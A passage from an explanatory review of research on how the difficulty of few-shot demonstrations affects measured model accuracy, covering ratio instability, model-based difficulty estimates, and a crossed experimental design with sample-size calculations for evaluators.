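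The figure is also unstable because its denominator, a gain of 7.2 points, is small. The SGR would be 244% if the test-level shots had scored two points lower, which is four answers out of 200, and 138% if they had scored two points higher. If we treat the scores as independent, the 95% interval for the denominator runs from about −1 to 15 points, which includes zero, where the ratio is undefined.

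The db(3,20) results are more extreme. DeepSeek-reasoner scored 31.5% zero-shot, 32.0% with test-level shots and 47.0% with easy ones, so its SGR is 15.5/0.5, or 3,100%. The 0.5-point denominator represents a single question. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 14.5%, 13.8% and 14.6% respectively, so its SGR is −14%, even though it scored slightly higher with easy shots than with the other two prompts.

Averaging the scores before dividing helps. Across the four harder test sets and all four models, the average gain was 13.4 points with easy demonstrations and 8.0 with test-level demonstrations, an SGR of about 167%. The two gains are still more informative than their ratio.

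In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) decided against such a ratio because models they trained only on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on all the problems. They also compared easy and hard examples in prompts, using mathematics models of 7 and 34 billion parameters. The solutions in the prompts came from the PRM800K and MetaMath collections.

| Model and source of solutions | Easy examples | Hardest examples | All levels |
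|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PRM800K | 14.0% | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| 7B, MetaMath | 14.2% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| 34B, PRM800K | 18.2% | 15.8% | 18.6% |
| 34B, MetaMath | 19.8% | 21.8% | 20.6% |

Easy examples did better than the hardest ones with PRM800K solutions and worse with MetaMath solutions, and the averages are nearly equal. With 500 test questions, chance could explain all these differences. The test also mixed all five difficulty levels of the MATH benchmark, and nearly half of its questions were probably from the three levels that Sun and colleagues call easy. The table is therefore weak evidence about accuracy on hard questions.

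### Difficulty for people and for models

The main challenge to Hase and colleagues comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They argue that human ratings are a poor guide to what models find hard, and they estimated difficulty from the recorded answers of thousands of models. Their method comes from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and chooses the values that best fit the answers under the formula

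P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%.

These estimates barely matched human measures of difficulty. In MATH, the correlation between estimated difficulty and the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. The highest correlation on any dataset was 0.56, for answer length in MATH. A set of questions that people call hard may therefore contain many that are easy for models, which would make easy-to-hard transfer look better than it is.

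Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group, and tested it on the others. Training on the easiest questions helped with neighbouring groups, but the benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below the zero-shot score. Training on the hardest questions often either didn't improve accuracy on the easy ones or reduced it.

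The result from Kordi and colleagues is good evidence against assuming that easy examples will work however much harder the test questions are. It is weaker evidence about demonstrations, because fine-tuning can damage abilities that a prompt would not affect. Kordi and colleagues also used models already trained to follow instructions, while the main results of Hase and colleagues come from a base model, which has more to gain from any example that clarifies the task. Both results may be right for the models and methods they cover.

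### Harder and mixed demonstrations

Some studies favour examples that are harder than the typical test question. *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) used the eight solved examples with the most reasoning steps. On GSM8K, these averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 2.8 for random examples. They raised accuracy over random examples from 49.7% to 55.4% for a version of GPT-3, and from 60.4% to 66.6% for Codex, a related model for programming. With about 1,300 test questions, gains of that size are probably real. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, the long examples helped GPT-3 but not Codex.

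Examples with more steps also contain more text and add to the total number of steps in the prompt, so Fu and colleagues tried to separate these effects. On 200 GSM8K questions, accuracy was 51% with 24 examples of 3 steps each and 58.5% with 8 examples of 9 steps each, although both prompts had 72 steps. But accuracy was 57% with the eight examples that were longest in characters, almost as high as with the eight that had the most steps. On MathQA, another mathematics dataset, accuracy was only 31% with the longest examples and 42.5% with those that had the most steps. The number of steps per example therefore seems to matter, though the GSM8K differences are small for 200 questions.

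It is less clear which questions benefited. According to the paper's text, complex examples mainly improved accuracy on questions with few steps. But according to the caption of the accompanying figure, simple examples were better for simple questions on GSM8K, and complex examples were better for complex questions. Because of this conflict, readers cannot use the result to decide how to match examples to hard questions.

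The result may conflict with the arithmetic experiment because the models needed different help from the examples. Long examples led Codex to write longer solutions, which probably helped a model that would otherwise skip steps. A reasoning model already writes long solutions, so short examples may be enough to keep it following the altered rule. No study has tested this explanation by giving both long and short examples to both kinds of model.

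An evaluator can also mix difficulty levels. In *Curriculum Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) took the example most similar to the test question from each of the five levels of MATH. Across five models, this raised accuracy by an average of about 1.5 points over random examples. Choosing the five most similar examples regardless of level scored only 0.1 to 0.5 points lower than the mixed set, so most of the gain came from similarity.

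Vu and colleagues report that the improvement grew from 2% on easy problems to 6% on hard ones. These must be relative gains, since gains of 2 to 6 percentage points could not average 1.5 points. Ordering the examples from easy to hard made no difference. One small model scored 4.5% with that order and 4.6% with a random order.

The order of examples may matter more in long prompts. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 worked examples. On mathematics and detective stories, reordering the same examples changed accuracy more as their number grew. Arranging 64 examples so that each was close in content to the next raised accuracy by up to 5.4 points.

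Chung and colleagues also recommend examples that are easy for the model to understand, by which they mean examples whose solutions fit what the model already knows, not simpler problems. For weaker models, solutions that the model had written itself worked best. A simple problem can be difficult in this sense if its solution is in an unfamiliar style, so their advice does not directly support using db(1,6) for a test on db(3,20).

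### Easier problems and different problems

A demonstration can differ from the test questions in form as well as in difficulty. Easy two-step planning problems may help with five-step ones because the procedure is the same. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested both this kind of transfer and transfer of the same procedure to another representation, such as from program code to ordinary language. Most ways of training on easier problems improved accuracy on harder ones in the same representation, but the benefit across representations was close to zero or negative. These were also training experiments, but they suggest that a change of form can matter more than a change of difficulty.

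de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, studied changes of distribution in prompts directly. Four models solved nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of zeros. Demonstrations always came from one distribution, and the test questions came from five, each further from it than the last. Accuracy fell as the distance grew. The fitted decline was steepest for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, with a slope of −1.4 compared with −0.5 for a plain description of the task, though the steeper figure varied widely between models and tasks.

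This result warrants caution about demonstrations that differ from the test questions, but it does not show that matching ones would have done better. De Wynter did not try demonstrations from the shifted distributions, and some shifts, such as a change in the size of a maze, may have made the questions themselves harder. De Wynter also left out reasoning models, which gained the most from easy examples in the arithmetic experiment. De Wynter recommends testing several prompts, numbers of examples and distributions before drawing conclusions about a model.

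More recently, in *Game2Real-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 2 to 27 billion parameters one solved toy-game puzzle, chosen at random, before each of 400 questions about real photographs, videos and similar material. Each example showed the puzzle and its final answer, with no working. They repeated the test with three random assignments of puzzles to questions.

Average accuracy fell by 1.3 points, but the effect depended on the kind of question. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on questions about satisfying several constraints at once and fell by 4.9 points on questions about fine visual detail, where all four models did worse. One 9-billion-parameter model improved from 24.3% to 39.9% on the constraint questions, but by only 1.5 points overall.

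Liu and colleagues tested 25 models on both kinds of question, and most did worse on the toy games than on the real images. The experiment therefore mainly tests examples from a different setting rather than easier ones. It also had no condition that used a real image as the example, so the losses could come from the games or from having any unrelated example in the prompt.

### How easy examples can understate ability

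Easy demonstrations may leave out something the model needs. A db(1,6) demonstration has no nested brackets, so it cannot show the order in which to work through them. Its solution takes two or three steps, but a typical db(3,20) problem takes about 20. A model that copies the length of this solution may stop writing out its steps and make mistakes it would otherwise avoid. Fu and colleagues found that Codex wrote shorter solutions after simple examples than after complex ones.

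Easy demonstrations lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy when the arithmetic prompts gave the steps as a list, so an evaluator who tried only that combination would have underestimated the model.

Hard examples can cause the same problem by being long. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random demonstrations with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved demonstrations were much longer, and the model sometimes answered one of them instead of the test question. When the researchers used fewer of them, so that both prompts were the same length, accuracy returned to about 68.1%, so prompt length seems to have caused most of the drop.

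The same could be true when easy examples beat hard ones. Ten db(1,6) expressions contain about 26 operations, the same as three or four db(2,20) expressions. An evaluator could test whether ease matters apart from length by comparing ten easy examples with four that are as hard as the test questions.

An evaluator who has only easy examples for a safety test should say so when reporting a low score, because better examples might raise it. But if the model in the hypothetical intrusion test scored 68% on difficult break-ins after seeing only simple ones, the result shouldn't be discounted because the examples were simple.

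### A crossed design

An evaluator needs five conditions to separate the effect of selection method from that of demonstration difficulty: one zero-shot and four few-shot, which combine random or iterative selection with easy or test-level demonstrations. The scores below are invented and are all for the same hard questions.

| | Test-level examples | Easy examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76% | 81% |
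| Iteratively selected | 78% | 82% |

Zero-shot accuracy is 72%. Selecting examples instead of drawing them at random adds 2 points with test-level examples and 1 point with easy ones, as seen by comparing the rows within each column. Using easy examples instead of test-level ones adds 5 points with random examples and 4 with selected ones, as seen by comparing the columns within each row. An evaluator who compared only selected easy examples with random test-level ones would find a 6-point gain and could wrongly credit all of it to selection.

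The effects of ease and selection may also depend on each other. If the score with random easy examples were 76% instead of 81%, ease would add nothing by itself, but selecting among easy examples would add 6 points. Telling these two outcomes apart requires testing random easy examples, which the arithmetic experiment did not do.

A fair test could go as follows:

1. Before seeing any test results, write down the definition of "easy", the number, format and order of examples, the budget for selection, and the comparison that matters most.
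2. Set aside hard questions for the final test, and remove any that also appear in the candidate pool.
3. Build several sets of demonstrations for each of the four arms that use them. For the iterative arms, run the whole selection procedure again for each set.
4. Test every arm once on the same held-out hard questions, with the same instructions and the same method of reading answers.
5. Compare the arms question by question, and report the results at each level of difficulty separately.

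An evaluator who also wants to report one best prompt should choose it before the final test, by scoring a few candidate sets of demonstrations on a separate batch of hard questions. The arithmetic loop collected its easy demonstrations from failures on easy problems and did not include a test of whether they helped with hard ones.

The evaluator should not use the same answers to sort questions by difficulty and to measure improvement. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sorts questions by how often a model solves them without added context. Questions count as easy if the model solves them at least 80% of the time and as medium if it solves them 25% to 80% of the time. A model may fail a question several times by chance, which puts the question in the hard group, and then do better on the next attempt regardless of the prompt. Zero-shot answers collected after the sorting give a fair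 baseline.

That study found that correct demonstrations improved accuracy more on easy and medium questions than on hard ones, but Vu and colleagues found larger gains on hard questions. In either case, the average gain across all difficulty levels would poorly predict the gain on hard questions.

### The number of questions

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a 5-point difference near 80% accuracy, say between 77.5% and 82.5%. A common standard is an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it does not. If each arm answers its own questions, the number needed per arm is

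n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. This gives 7.84 × 0.319 / 0.0025, or about 1,000 questions. With 200 questions per arm, as in the arithmetic experiment, the difference would have to be about 11 points.

Giving both arms the same questions usually reduces the number. Questions that both prompts get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which prompt is better. What matters is the share *d* on which exactly one prompt succeeds, and the formula becomes

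n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Share of questions on which only one prompt succeeds | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 |
| 15% | about 460 |
| 20% | about 620 |
| 32%, as with independent answers | about 1,000 |

A small pilot can estimate this share. If it is unknown, 1,000 questions is a sensible number, all at the difficulty the evaluator cares about. Spreading them over five levels would leave 200 at each, usually too few to detect a 5-point difference at any one level.

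The crossed design lets the evaluator estimate the effect of ease with fewer questions per arm, because averaging the random and iterative comparisons uses all four arms. About 500 questions per arm would be enough if the answers are independent. Testing whether selection works better with easy examples takes about 2,000 per arm for a 5-point difference, because the evaluator has to subtract one difference from another.

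These figures don't account for luck in the choice of demonstrations. If the true accuracy of different sets varies by 2.3 points, the spread that Li and colleagues measured, comparing one easy set with one test-level set adds a standard error of about 3.3 points, regardless of the number of questions. With ten sets in each arm, this falls to about 1 point. An evaluator who pairs the sets across arms in advance can use each set for a tenth of the questions, so the extra sets need not increase the number of test answers.
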